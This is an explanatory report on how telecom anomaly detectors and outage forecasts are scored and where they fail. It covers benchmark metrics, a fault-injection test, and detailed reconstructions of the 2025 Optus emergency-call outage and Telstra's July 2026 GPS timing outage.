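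Some benchmarks also make detectors appear to raise alarms earlier than they could in live use. A live detector can score a window only after the window's last reading arrives. *Surprised by Attention* (2026) assigned each score to the middle of the window to fit the TSB-AD benchmark's scoring. With a 100-minute window, this would date an alarm about 50 minutes before a live system could raise it.

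### AUC-ROC and the precision-recall curve

Testers can avoid choosing a threshold by using an ROC curve, which plots recall at every threshold against the share of healthy windows that the detector wrongly flags. The area under the curve, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty window gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

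AUC-ROC does not depend on how common faults are, so it is useful for comparing tests with different fault rates. But it does not show how many false alarms engineers would face. The hypothetical detector would stay at the same point on the ROC curve even though its precision fell from 31% to about 4% when faults became rarer.

The precision-recall curve shows this fall in precision. Guessing gives an area under the curve (PR-AUC) roughly equal to the prevalence of faults in the test data, so a test with many faults makes a detector look better, and figures from tests with different prevalences are not comparable. Neither PR-AUC nor ROC-AUC measures how late the alarms come or how well the detector works at the threshold the operator will use.

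PR-AUC is harder to inflate by repeated attempts than AUC-ROC. In Lyu's test, the best of 41 no-skill attempts came within 10% of the best real AUC-ROC on 60% of the recordings, but within 10% of the best real PR-AUC on only 8%. However, on one of five other public datasets, VUS-PR, which also uses precision and recall, could be inflated the same way on a quarter of the recordings.

### Unreliable labels and deliberate faults

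All these scores depend on the labels, which are often poor. Roy and Minu cite audits that found systematic labelling errors in well-known attack datasets, including labels that depended on the attacker's address and the recording time. With such labels, a model can score higher by learning the address. Other errors lower a detector's score, since a correct alarm counts as false if nobody labelled the fault. Some public data may also be too easy, since the plain average scored 0.886.

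Engineers on live networks record false alarms when they check them, but a missed fault goes unrecorded until a customer complains. *Evaluation Methodology for Network Anomaly Detection* (Anjum, 2026) therefore treats the number of missed faults in live records as a minimum.

Fault injection avoids much of this uncertainty. Engineers deliberately break a test system on a recorded schedule, then use the schedule as the ground truth. Anjum, of the Canadian company Phono Technologies, recommends this method in a draft submitted to the IETF in September 2026. The draft has a single author and is not an adopted standard. It addresses an omission in the Swisscom design, which calls for few false positives and false negatives but doesn't specify how to measure them.

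The draft's appendix summarises Anjum's own test of eight machine-learning detectors on two cloud systems, one with 14 software services and the other with 7. Anjum recorded 24 hours of normal operation, then ran 40 fault scenarios ten times each, for 400 runs in total. The faults included delays, failed requests, overloaded processors, full memory and combinations of these. Each fault lasted five minutes and was followed by five minutes of recovery, which the main results exclude. Anjum kept each run whole when dividing the data, and used 60-second windows. Between 27% and 41% of the windows were faulty, depending on the type of telemetry.

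At the chosen threshold, three of the eight detectors had an F1 of 0.582 on the numerical measurements, the same as a program that flags everything. All three were autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct normal readings and flag those they reconstruct badly. Their AUC-ROC was between 0.17 and 0.22, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because they usually gave faulty windows lower anomaly scores than healthy ones. Reversing the scores would turn an AUC-ROC of 0.2 into 0.8, so the scores did help distinguish faulty windows from healthy ones.

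The best detector had an F1 of 0.906 and an AUC-ROC of 0.960. When Anjum recalculated its F1 for a fault prevalence of 5%, it fell to 0.670, and faults on a live network are usually rarer than that. On another team's dataset, the detector's AUC-ROC was between 0.33 and 0.52, no better than guessing. An older method that isolates unusual readings did best on that dataset, with an AUC-ROC of up to 0.95.

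Scores also varied with window length. In a side test, one detector had an AUC-ROC of 0.916 with 30-second windows, but 0.509 with 10-second windows and 0.553 with 60-second windows. Its F1 was still about 0.74 with the 10- and 60-second windows. The side test used less data than the main test, where the same detector reached an AUC-ROC of 0.776 with 60-second windows, so some of the variation may be chance.

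These results come from cloud software, not routers or mobile equipment. The scoring problems also apply to network equipment because they arise from the arithmetic and the test design, but the detectors may rank differently there. The fault runs took 33.5 hours, too short to include weekly traffic cycles or drift. The test also did not measure detection delay or include rule-based detectors. Fault injection covers only the faults that engineers think to cause.

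Anjum recommends ranking detectors mainly by AUC-ROC, with PR-AUC alongside it, while Lyu prefers scores that use precision and recall. Precision and recall are more useful to an operator deciding whether its engineers could cope with the alarms, if both are measured on data with a realistic proportion of anomalies.

### What to ask for in a test report

A buyer or official should ask the vendor for:

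- a replay of the operator's own past incidents, including some that customers reported and no system flagged, with any older detector run on the same data for comparison;
- the prevalence in the test data, the F1 of a program that flags everything, and the number of false alarms a day to expect on the operator's network;
- precision and recall without point adjustment, with the share of whole incidents caught as a separate figure;
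- an explanation of how the testers divided the data, confirming that no incident appears in both training and test data;
- the method for choosing the threshold, whether it used labelled faults, and the results with shorter and longer windows;
- AUC-ROC and PR-AUC for every run, not just the best one, and results for individual sites as well as the average;
- the share of incidents caught within a deadline that the operator sets, such as the time it usually takes customers to start calling;
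- the score of a simple method on the same data, and results on at least one dataset that a different team collected.

The replay is probably the most valuable item because it uses the operator's own equipment and faults. It is also the hardest to fake if the operator withholds some of the incidents until the vendor has finalized the threshold.

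## How a real outage goes unnoticed

An operator can replay a past incident only if someone recorded it, and some serious outages leave little trace in the operator's monitoring. This happens in four common ways.

- Totals can hide a local loss. If every call from one town fails, the national count of calls may hardly change.
- Engineers may discount an alarm because they are working on the network and expect some disturbance.
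- Missing data can look like good news. If failed calls never reach the equipment that counts failures, the count stays at zero.
- The failing service may carry little traffic. Emergency calls are a small part of all calls, so they can stop while the overall figures look healthy.

All four contributed to an outage at the Australian operator Optus on 18 September 2025, when most emergency calls through one part of its network failed for almost 14 hours. Reports on the outage do not describe Optus's monitoring as using machine learning. The case is still relevant to machine-learning detectors, because most of the problems were in the data the monitoring received and in how people responded to its alarms, and any detector depends on both.

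### How the outage began

Optus had hired the Finnish equipment maker Nokia to run parts of its network. The work included upgrading 18 firewalls, which filter network traffic. The first 15 upgrades succeeded, according to *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity by Lorin Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex systems. The sixteenth firewall was at the Regency Park exchange in South Australia.

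Optus's board later commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, an experienced Australian executive, and published it in December 2025. According to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week*, which reprints coverage from an Australian telecoms newsletter, the review found that engineers could normally upgrade this type of firewall without isolating it from the network, and had done so in six earlier upgrades. This time, an Optus engineer chose to isolate the equipment as a precaution.

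To do that, Nokia's staff had to lock a session border gateway, the equipment that phone calls pass through. A lock stops new calls, so engineers should first redirect traffic to another gateway, Optus told a Senate inquiry in a submission covered by iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*. Optus's instructions did not clearly include that step. Nokia's staff then chose a 2022 procedure that left it out, and three Nokia reviewers did not notice the omission.

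Nokia also classified the change as having "no impact", which let it bypass a deeper engineering review. The plan was to lock the gateway on the first night and upgrade the firewall on the second. If the engineers had done both in one session, the gateway would have been locked for about six hours.

Nokia's engineers began work shortly after midnight. The first call to Triple Zero (000), Australia's emergency number, failed at 12:18am, according to a timeline from the technology news site EFTM (2025).

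### Why ordinary calls recovered and emergency calls did not

Ordinary calls failed only briefly, because phones registered again through other gateways. Each emergency call needed a new registration. When the usual gateway was unavailable, the phone had to choose another Optus gateway, another radio technology or another operator's network.

Phones normally use another operator's network for an emergency call, which is known as camping on, when their own network is completely down. Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, told senators in February 2026 that the Optus network was still on air in this outage, and that some phones kept trying it before trying another network.

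A short timer may have made this worse. The timer controls how long a phone keeps trying to connect an emergency call before it tries something else. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 because some Google Pixel phones could not reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call. Other Australian operators use 150 to 600 seconds. Schott identified the short timer as the main technical difference between Optus and its competitors, but did not settle why so many calls failed to camp on to another network.

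In laboratory tests, whether a call got through depended on the phone. When the network rejected an iPhone's call within 10 seconds, the phone usually tried a second address and often got through. When the network did not respond, the phone searched for a 3G network, although Australia has shut those down. Some phones then reached another operator after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did.

Of 605 emergency call attempts, 455 (about 75%) failed and 150 connected. Of the calls that connected, 84 took another path within Optus and 66 used the Telstra or TPG networks. Some reports wrongly give 605 as the number of failures.

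Sources also differ on how many deaths to link to the outage. An Optus statement of 21 September 2025, which the Department of Infrastructure later released under freedom of information law, referred to four people who died and could not reach emergency services. iTnews later reported at least three deaths, and Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure*, written after Schott's review, counted two. None of these figures establishes that a successful call would have saved any of the people who died.

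### Why the national total looked normal

Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which can hide a serious regional failure. Suppose a hypothetical country expects 10,000 emergency calls a day, 600 of them from one region. If 450 of that region's calls fail, the region loses 75% of its calls, but the loss is only 4.5% of the national total.

| | Expected calls | Calls that connect | Change |
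|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 10,000 | 9,550 | −4.5% |
| Affected region | 600 | 150 | −75% |

If the national total normally varies by up to 5% from day to day, a fall of 4.5% sets off no alarm.

The regional figure is very different. The usual measure of how far a count strays from its average is the standard deviation. If people call independently of one another, it is roughly the square root of the average:

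√600 ≈ 24.5, and 450 ÷ 24.5 ≈ 18

The regional count has therefore fallen by about 18 standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. Real demand varies more than this formula allows, since a heatwave or a public holiday affects many callers at once. But even if such events added a further standard deviation of 5%, the drop would still be more than 11 standard deviations.

A regional count would also reveal the problem quickly. If calls were spread evenly over the day, the region would receive about 6 in the first hour instead of the expected 25, a drop of almost four standard deviations. Detection would take longer at night, when fewer people call.

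A learned detector that received only the national total would have the same limit. It could narrow the range of normal values by accounting for the weekday or the weather, but even the best baseline in the Vodacom test was off by almost 5% on average. More importantly, once a monitoring system adds the regions together and discards the separate counts, no model can identify which region lost its calls.

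Monitoring smaller areas can cause more false alarms, because small counts can fall to zero by chance. An area that averages four emergency calls a day will have none on about 2% of days. With 300 such areas, an alarm for every day without calls would produce five or six false alarms a day. Operators can avoid some of these false alarms by measuring the share of call attempts that fail, if they can see the failed attempts.

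### Why Telstra saw nothing unusual

Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls from every network and passes them to the police, fire and ambulance services, did not detect the Optus outage either. According to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*, Telstra answers about 32,000 emergency calls on an average day. The 455 failed calls were about 1.4% of that, well within normal variation.

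Another possible sign of the outage was a rise in calls from Optus customers reaching Telstra through other networks. There were only 66 of these calls over 14 hours, from a large part of the country, and Telstra told the Senate inquiry that it could not distinguish such a small rise from normal traffic.

The failed calls never reached Telstra. Its systems worked as intended, and it found "no evidence of missed or failed emergency calls" at its end. That finding was accurate, but it is little evidence that people could get through, because Telstra's equipment cannot count a call that another operator blocks.

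Optus had a similar gap in its data because the failed calls had not reached its core emergency systems. Staff had to search for records deeper in the network, which took around 12 hours, according to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026), and delayed welfare checks on people who had tried to call. Optus's first estimate of the number of affected calls was also far too low. At about 2:20pm on the day of the outage, it texted Telstra that only about 10 calls seemed to be affected.

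A learned detector could make the same mistake if its developers take missing failure records to mean that there were no failures. The routing detector made a very similar mistake when it classified a sudden lack of messages as stability. To avoid this mistake, the monitoring system needs separate values for "no failures" and "no data", and a way to check that calls are arriving at all.

### The two alarms that engineers put down to the upgrade

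Some warnings did not depend on the national total. At 12:20am, two minutes after the first failed emergency call, Nokia opened a ticket because of a spike in its monitoring graphs. Nokia's engineers assumed the planned work had caused it. Another alarm followed about half an hour later. Optus opened an incident at 12:47am and asked Nokia whether it was related to the firewall work, but nobody investigated further.

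Engineers then ran the routine checks that follow a change, but missed that call failure rates were rising when they should have been falling.

Optus initially gave a different impression. In a draft public statement sent to the government on 20 September, it said it had received "no alarms" about emergency calls failing to connect, and that initial testing and monitoring had not indicated any problem with calls connecting. At a press conference that afternoon, Rue said telemetry had shown nothing abnormal after the change, but added that Optus did not specifically monitor whether it was carrying emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*.

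Optus's statement was about alarms for failed emergency calls, while Schott described more general alarms that went off during the work. Two things can both be true: no alarm identified the emergency-call failure, and other alarms gave engineers a reason to look for one. The claim that testing and monitoring showed no problem is harder to reconcile with the rising failure rates. The Nightly's *‘Unbelievable’: Senator slams Optus CEO Stephen Rue as he blames staff* reports that Optus later told the Senate inquiry that "alarms were not acted on at the time".

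When an operator says it had no alarm, it is worth asking whether an alarm for that fault existed and whether other alarms went off around the same time.

### Was it carelessness?

Schott listed at least ten mistakes and attributed them to "a lack of care about a critical service" and a lack of discipline in following procedures. Schott was astounded that engineers could overlook alarms because of an ongoing upgrade, when the upgrade might have caused a real problem.

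Hochstein objects that this judgment relies on hindsight. Engineers receive ambiguous signals all the time, and it is easier to see a problem in a graph after an outage. Hochstein wishes Schott had asked why dismissing the alarms made sense to the engineers at the time, and whether their dashboards made the rising failure rate hard to see. Hochstein also argues that the engineer who locked the gateway was correctly following a procedure that colleagues had chosen and reviewed, so calling this step a lack of discipline explains little.

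Suppose 100 planned upgrades each set off an alarm, and in 98 cases the disturbance is harmless. An engineer who dismisses every alarm will be right 98% of the time and will miss both real failures. After enough harmless alarms, the engineer will feel that experience justifies dismissing the next one. Telling engineers to be more careful is unlikely to change that by itself.

Hochstein concedes that Schott may not have had access to the people who could explain these decisions. Some evidence also supports Schott. The second alarm and the rising failure rates gave engineers further chances to question their explanation, and they could have checked it with a few test calls. If 75% of emergency calls through the affected equipment were failing, there was about a 98% chance that at least one of three independent test calls would fail. Optus tested Triple Zero only after the South Australian ambulance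 service contacted it at 1:31pm.

Both explanations can be partly right. The alarms were probably ambiguous, and Optus had no reliable way to work out what they meant. Engineers could address this by writing down before a change which disturbances they expect and for how long, and treating anything else as a possible new fault.

A learned detector might not have helped. It might have given the spike a high anomaly score, but people already knew that something unusual had happened and misjudged the cause. A model trained on alarms that an operator's engineers had dismissed during maintenance could even learn to give similar alarms a low priority.

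### Callers who reported the fault

Five customers also contacted Optus between 10:13am and 2:11pm to report that they could not reach Triple Zero, and one of them asked for advice about buying a new phone. The call-centre staff followed a script that focused on whether the caller was in immediate danger, and did not escalate any of the reports.

Optus explained on 21 September that it had not warned the call centre to look out for the failures because it had not yet detected them. The network team relied on its monitoring, and the call centre, which had received no warning, did not pass on the reports that would have shown the monitoring was wrong.

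Five calls would barely change a chart of customer complaints, so an engineer or a model monitoring it would probably miss them. But the calls were unusually informative, because people rarely report that an emergency number does not work. If the call centre had escalated the report at 10:13am, Optus could have started testing more than three hours earlier.

Optus declared a major incident at 1:51pm, and at 2:20pm it told Nokia to unlock the gateway. Service returned within minutes. Optus had taken more than 13 hours from the first warning signs to understand that emergency calls were failing.

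### What Optus changed, and the court case

Within days, Optus began monitoring emergency call volumes and failure rates state by state, and required its call centre to escalate any report of a Triple Zero failure. By February 2026 it was also making about 2,000 emergency test calls a day across much smaller regions.

Test calls are useful because they do not depend on how many customers need help, but they can still miss a short or partial failure. If Optus divided 2,000 daily test calls evenly among 300 areas, each area would get one about every three and a half hours.

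Optus had another outage on 11 September 2026, which disrupted voice calls in parts of four states and territories for 76 minutes. The company says its monitoring identified the hardware fault within minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Latest Optus outage less severe than before*. That would be far faster than in 2025, although a hardware fault that interrupts ordinary calls is much easier to notice. The outage still blocked 46 emergency calls, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026).

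The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the country's telecoms regulator, took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court in July 2026 over the 2025 outage. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 contraventions of the company's obligations to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each contravention, or about A$251 million in total, but the court could impose much less.

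The 1,005 alleged contraventions are more than twice the 455 failed attempts in Schott's count. ACMA may be counting repeated calls from the same phone, or some calls under both obligations. Optus companies had already paid more than A$12 million in penalties over a November 2023 outage, after which Optus had to correct its count of failed emergency calls from 229 to at least 2,697, according to the Australian Government.

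### Telstra's timing fault of July 2026

Telstra had a large outage on 8 July 2026. Unlike the Optus failure, it disrupted ordinary calls and data as well as emergency calls, and at its peak it affected about 45% of calls and data sessions on the mobile network. The cause was still hard to find because it was in a system that operations staff barely monitored.

The system supplied the date and time to equipment in the mobile network. At 2:50am, engineers in Melbourne finished replacing the housing of a time server and switched it back on. The server took its time from a GPS card, which restarted with a date in 2006. GPS satellites broadcast a week number that returns to zero after 1,024 weeks, or nearly 20 years, and the card lacked a software update it needed to work out which 1,024-week period it was in.

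Telstra had known about the update but decided that the GPS card did not need it, because the server was then taking its time from another source. When the server lost that source in October 2025, staff switched it to the GPS card but did not properly document the change, so nobody reconsidered the update. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026) reports this sequence from Telstra's evidence to the Senate.

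The wrong date then spread because the time servers could set their clocks from one another. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), an external review that Telstra commissioned, describes how sources that appeared independent were reinforcing one another's errors. Once most of the available sources gave the year as 2006, other equipment adopted the wrong date and began to fail, and some of it stopped registering phones.

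An anomaly detector that compared these clocks with one another could have made the same mistake, because the clocks increasingly agreed. It would have needed an independent source for the correct time. Technology Audit Partners do not report that the monitoring used machine learning, but this limitation applies to both rules and learned models.

Technology Audit Partners identified several problems with visibility:

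- Alarms from the time servers did not appear in the standard monitoring tools. A few people checked them in a separate system, and only during business hours.
- Alarms from the equipment that received the wrong time lacked the right severity and enough detail to help engineers find the cause.
- Nobody checked after the work that the server was supplying the correct time.
- Support staff could not find a record of that night's change, or of whom to contact about the server. The two main engineers who had worked on the change were by then on a mandatory rest break.

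The outage also affected the systems that collect performance measurements. A fault that damages both the network and its monitoring is especially hard to diagnose because engineers may lose measurements just when they need them.

Telstra's staff received a flood of timing alarms at 4:20am, an hour and a half after the server came back on. Nine minutes later, another system raised an alarm because unusually many customers were searching the web for Telstra outages. This signal from outside the network arrived almost as soon as the network's own alarms, but it showed only that customers had noticed a problem. Telstra did not isolate the faulty server until 7:11am.

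Engineers at Optus knew about the planned work and used it to explain away the alarms, while the people responding at Telstra did not know about the planned work there and lost time looking for the cause. A monitoring system that shows recent changes beside each alarm could help in both cases, if engineers treat a recent change as a possible cause of harm and not as a reason to stop investigating.

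The Telstra outage also shows that test calls can miss a partial failure. Telstra's first emergency test calls succeeded even though some customers were already having trouble. Over the whole outage, 58,835 emergency calls connected and Telstra initially counted 604 that failed, a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, there is about a four in five chance that 20 test calls would all succeed. The rate was probably higher during the worst hours, but a few successful tests still could not rule out a partial failure.

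Technology Audit Partners later found eight more failed emergency calls, according to SBS News' *Revealed* (2026). Telstra reported no adverse outcomes from any of the failed calls. It has since moved the affected equipment to newer time servers and added monitoring and alarms, according to its *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage*.

Telstra still cannot tell how many medical alarms and personal safety devices lost service, because these devices generally look like any other data connection on its systems.

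## How outages are forecast, and how far forecasts can be trusted

At Optus and Telstra, engineers started looking for the fault only after calls had begun to fail. Outage forecasting is meant to give engineers an earlier warning. A forecast describes an event, such as a mobile site losing service, and the period in which it may happen, called the horizon. Some forecasts give a yes or no, while others give a probability or the number of customers expected to lose service.

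### Three kinds of forecast

| | Equipment about to fail | Service about to degrade | Outages from weather or loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What goes in** | Readings from one part, such as temperature, light level and error counts | Recent traffic, signal strength and dropped packets | Wind, rain, soil moisture, tree cover and past power cuts |
| **What the model predicts** | Which parts are most likely to fail | Whether a connection or service will slow down or drop | How many customers will lose power, and where |
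| **Typical horizon** | Days or weeks | Seconds to hours | Hours to days |
| **What follows** | Engineers replace the part or move traffic off it | Software reroutes traffic or switches connection | Managers position crews and generators |

Equipment failures are the most natural outages to forecast because parts that wear out often show signs of it. Notaro (2024) reviewed cloud computing research in *AI-based Proactive Failure Management in Large-scale Cloud Environments* and found that most attempts to predict failures concerned hardware parts and the availability of individual machines. Basikolo and Basikolo, in *Towards Zero Downtime*, cite a 2016 study in which symptoms appeared about nine days before network equipment failed. Forecasts made in the last four days before a failure were up to 99.9% accurate, though accuracy is a poor measure of forecasts when failures are rare.

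A forecast of this kind can be useful without being exact. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (2026) describes a system for data centres with several million optical transceivers, the devices that send and receive light through fibre. Fixed rules first pick out unusual readings. A learned model then ranks the links by risk, and language models diagnose the worst cases. The ranking helps engineers as long as most of the failing links are near the top.

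Forecasts of service failures often leave no time for a person to act. *Measurement-Driven Early Warning for Resilient 5G NSA Railway Networks* (2025) uses recordings from a commercial 5G network on a metro line to compare six models meant to warn of a failed connection a few seconds ahead. Software therefore has to respond on its own, and engineers can review its rules only beforehand.

The storm models discussed below predict power cuts, not telecoms outages. They matter to telecoms operators because mobile sites and exchanges need electricity, and their backup batteries eventually run out. But a forecast that 20% of a county will lose power does not identify which mobile sites will go off air. Whether a site goes off air also depends on its backup power and on whether its fibre survives the storm.

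### Why forecasting is harder than detection

A detector looks for a fault that is already present, while a forecasting model has to find signs of one that hasn't happened yet. The forecasting model also has few examples to learn from. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok, 2026) found 28 dates with widespread power cuts in six years of records from the US East Coast. A model trained on this dataset is learning from only 28 events, although the dataset looks large because each date supplies data from many counties.

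Some causes of outages give no early sign. The day before the Optus outage, gateway telemetry could not have shown that engineers were about to lock the gateway without redirecting calls. To forecast the outage, a model would have needed the maintenance plan as an input and would have had to detect that the plan left out a step.

Checking the change itself may be better for faults like this. Notaro proposes a language model that estimates the risk of a command when an engineer enters it and blocks dangerous commands before they run.

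The records that models learn from can also be late or incomplete. Engineers open tickets after they notice a fault, so the time on the ticket may be well after the fault began. If a site fails at 10:00 and an engineer opens the ticket at 10:40, a model trained to forecast the ticket will treat the 40 minutes of failure as warning signs. It will score well in tests, but in live use it will forecast outages that customers are already experiencing. Short outages that end on their own may never get a ticket, in which case the model learns to treat the signs before them as harmless.

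Public data on power cuts has similar gaps. Essus and colleagues used records collected from power companies' websites at irregular intervals. They note that these companies have little incentive to publish more detail.

### When a correct forecast looks false

A forecast is hard to score when engineers prevent the outage it predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 sites, 40 of which would fail within a week without intervention. If engineers prevent all 40 failures, the records will show 100 false positives. Retraining on those records would teach the model to ignore good warning signs.

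An operator can also make the opposite mistake and count all 100 visits as prevented outages, although 60 of the sites would have stayed up without a visit.

Technicians can reduce this uncertainty by testing the parts they remove. Delaying repairs at a randomly chosen half of the flagged sites gives stronger evidence. For example, if 100 sites are flagged and 20 of the 50 delayed sites fail, about 40% of the forecasts were right. If 2 of the 50 repaired sites also fail, the early repairs prevented about 18 failures.

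This is acceptable only where a failure would do little harm, for example because neighbouring sites cover the same area. For equipment that carries emergency calls, an operator can instead run a new model for a few months without acting on its forecasts, maintain the network as before, and then compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Calibration, the Brier score and skill

Forecast probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. Of the sites given a 10% chance of failing tomorrow, about 10% should fail.

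The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far probabilities are from what happened. For N forecasts,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the site failed and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the site fails and 0.01 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a perfect set of forecasts scores 0.

When failures are rare, almost any cautious forecast gets a score near zero. Suppose 0.2% of sites fail each day and a program gives every site a 0.2% chance every day. Its average score is

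0.002 × (0.002 − 1)² + 0.998 × (0.002 − 0)² ≈ 0.002

The program is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell an engineer which site to visit. A program that always forecasts 0% also scores 0.002.

A skill score corrects this by comparing the model with a simple reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that does no better than the reference has a skill of 0, and a worse one has negative skill. With the 0.2% forecast as the reference, a Brier score of 0.002 means a skill of about 0.

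The following invented example covers 10,000 sites over ten days, which makes 100,000 daily forecasts. There were 200 failures.

| Forecast chance of failure | Number of forecasts | Failures expected | Failures observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97,000 | 97 | 97 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 2% |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 28 | 7% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25% |

The low forecasts are well calibrated, but sites with a 50% forecast failed only half as often as predicted. The skill is only about 0.01, even though the Brier score of 0.00197 looks excellent. Replacing the two highest forecasts with the observed failure rates, 7% and 25%, would raise the skill to about 0.04.

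The model could still help engineers choose which sites to inspect, because sites in the bottom row failed 125 times as often as the average site. Its skill is low mainly because nearly half of the failures happened at sites it rated at 0.1%. An operator therefore needs the table as well as the score.

A model may beat the 0.2% reference forecast just by learning that old sites fail more often than new ones, which engineers already know. A harder and fairer reference would use each site's own failure rate and the season.

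### Forecasts for networks and cloud services

An early study shows how a model can score well and still forecast poorly. Basikolo and Basikolo published it in September 2023 in a journal of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms. They used data from a test version of a 5G core network. In some runs, a program was set to drop packets at a steadily increasing rate for ten minutes, so that more and more phones failed to register. The model used the first ten seconds of data to predict whether there would be a failure at the ten-minute mark. It was trained on 600 runs and tested on 300.

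The model had an F1 of 0.901 and an accuracy of 0.84, so it misclassified 16% of the test runs. F1 equals 2TP ÷ (2TP + errors), where TP is the share of runs that the model correctly put in the class it was looking for. With errors at 16%, an F1 of 0.901 requires a TP of about 73%. At least 73% of the runs must therefore have belonged to that class, and a program that put every run in it would have had an F1 of at least 0.84.

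Only 150 of the 600 training runs contained a failure. If the test runs had a similar mix, the F1 of 0.901 must measure how well the model recognised healthy runs, and the model caught only about 45% of the failures.

The set-up was also closer to early detection than to forecasting, because the packet loss had already begun when the model made its prediction. The model had to recognise only one kind of fault, which always grew in the same way, whereas real faults are less regular.

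Forecasts for live services have had mixed results. *Robust Live Streaming over LEO Satellite Constellations* (2025) describes a program that forecasts short interruptions on Starlink, the satellite internet service, so that a video stream can prepare for them. In one configuration, it uses the last five minutes of data to forecast the next 30 seconds. Many interruptions happen when a connection passes from one satellite to another, and the program can calculate where the satellites are. Even so, it forecast only 38% of the interruptions (its recall). Its accuracy was 79%, but a program that never forecast an interruption would have been more accurate if interruptions took up less than about a fifth of the time.

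In cloud computing, *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) tested forecasts of monthly outage counts in very large machine-learning services, using seven years of records. TimesFM, a large model pretrained on many kinds of time series, was 1.3% to 12.4% more accurate than the next best method. A monthly count can help managers plan staffing, but it doesn't show engineers which service will fail or when.

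Operators rarely publish error rates for outage forecasts on their live networks, and many projects may never reach live use. *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS* (Lam, 2026), written for the research firm Analysys Mason, reports that many operators have AI automation trials that look convincing in controlled conditions but cannot move into live use.

### Storm models on storms they have not seen

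Storm-outage models have had more demanding tests. Essus and colleagues trained models on weather and power cuts in 13 states. They first tested them on a random fifth of the data, held back from training, as many earlier studies had done. They then held back one whole state at a time, and finally one whole event at a time, which is the closest to real use.

The table shows the average error in the predicted share of customers without power, in percentage points, and in the predicted number of customers without power per county. The ranges cover three sets of inputs.

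| Data held back for the test | Error in share of customers | Error in number of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | 5.5–6.0 | 1,720–1,807 |
| One state | 6.1–6.2 | 2,186–2,530 |
| One event | 7.6–8.8 | 2,675–3,347 |

The random test inflated the scores because the same storms appeared in both the training and the test data. A buyer relying on it would also have chosen the wrong model. The version that took its inputs from Prithvi WxC, a large weather model from NASA and IBM, had the lowest errors on the random test but the highest on unseen events.

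Essus and colleagues also compared the models with a simple baseline. For unseen events, no model did meaningfully better than the baseline at predicting the number of customers without power. When predicting the share of customers without power, the models consistently beat the baseline for hurricanes but not for winter storms or other events. In the test on unseen states, the models consistently did worse than the baseline in Delaware and Massachusetts.

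This result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The baseline had an unfair advantage in the state test because it always predicted the average of the test data, which a live forecaster could not know in advance. But the models also had an advantage because they used weather data reconstructed after the event, so their errors do not include weather forecasting errors. A fairer test would give the models the weather forecast issued the day before and calculate the baseline from past storms.

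Local models may forecast outages better. Essus and colleagues list a group of studies from Connecticut, Massachusetts and New Hampshire that covered 373 storms and tested their models on storms left out of training. The best of these models explained up to 80% of the variation in outages. Power companies also have detailed equipment records that public datasets lack. A telecoms operator should therefore ask for results that cover its own area and the kind of storm it is preparing for.

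Other tests on unseen storms had similar results. *From Forecast to Action* (2025) presents STO-CAST, which forecasts power cuts six hours ahead during tropical cyclones. In four tests, each on a storm left out of training, it did worse than on storms it had trained on, but its errors were of the same order of magnitude. This is encouraging, though the errors could still be several times as large.

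*Multimodal Power Outage Prediction for Rapid Disaster Response and Resource Allocation* (2024) used satellite images of lights at night to predict power outages in Florida. The researchers trained the model on two hurricanes and tested it on a third. After landfall, its predictions seemed to lag one time step behind events, because its data contained no sign that a hurricane was coming. Such a model may help show where power will return first, but it cannot be used to predict outages before the storm.

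### Elisa's claim of 80% fewer incidents

In July, Tomás (2026) reported one of the strongest claims for AI in network operations, made by the Finnish operator Elisa, in *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*. The 80% figure is probably the one Elisa vice-president Abir Hossain gave at an industry conference. According to TelcoTitans, Hossain said incidents had fallen by 83% over fifteen years.

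The TelcoTitans account does not define "incident" or give the starting number of incidents. Nokia's *The game changer*, a promotional profile of an Elisa executive, contains an earlier, narrower claim of 73% fewer "customer-impacted incidents" a decade after Elisa opened its first automated operations centre in 2010. If an operator changes what it counts as customer impact, the total can fall without any improvement in service.

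The fifteen-year comparison runs from 2011 to 2026, so it starts soon after a very bad period for Elisa. Nokia says that in 2008 the network had a growing number of incidents, dropped many calls and drew regular complaints in the press. Some of the later improvement may have been a recovery that better equipment and ordinary management could also have produced.

Incident counts can change a lot for other reasons. In Romania, incidents caused by natural phenomena fell 67%, from 45 in 2023 to 15 in 2024, according to Mobile Europe's *Romania's telcos are fixing faults faster*. Elisa's figure is more persuasive in this respect because it covers a long period, during which the network's data traffic grew more than twenty-fold, so one good year is unlikely to explain it.

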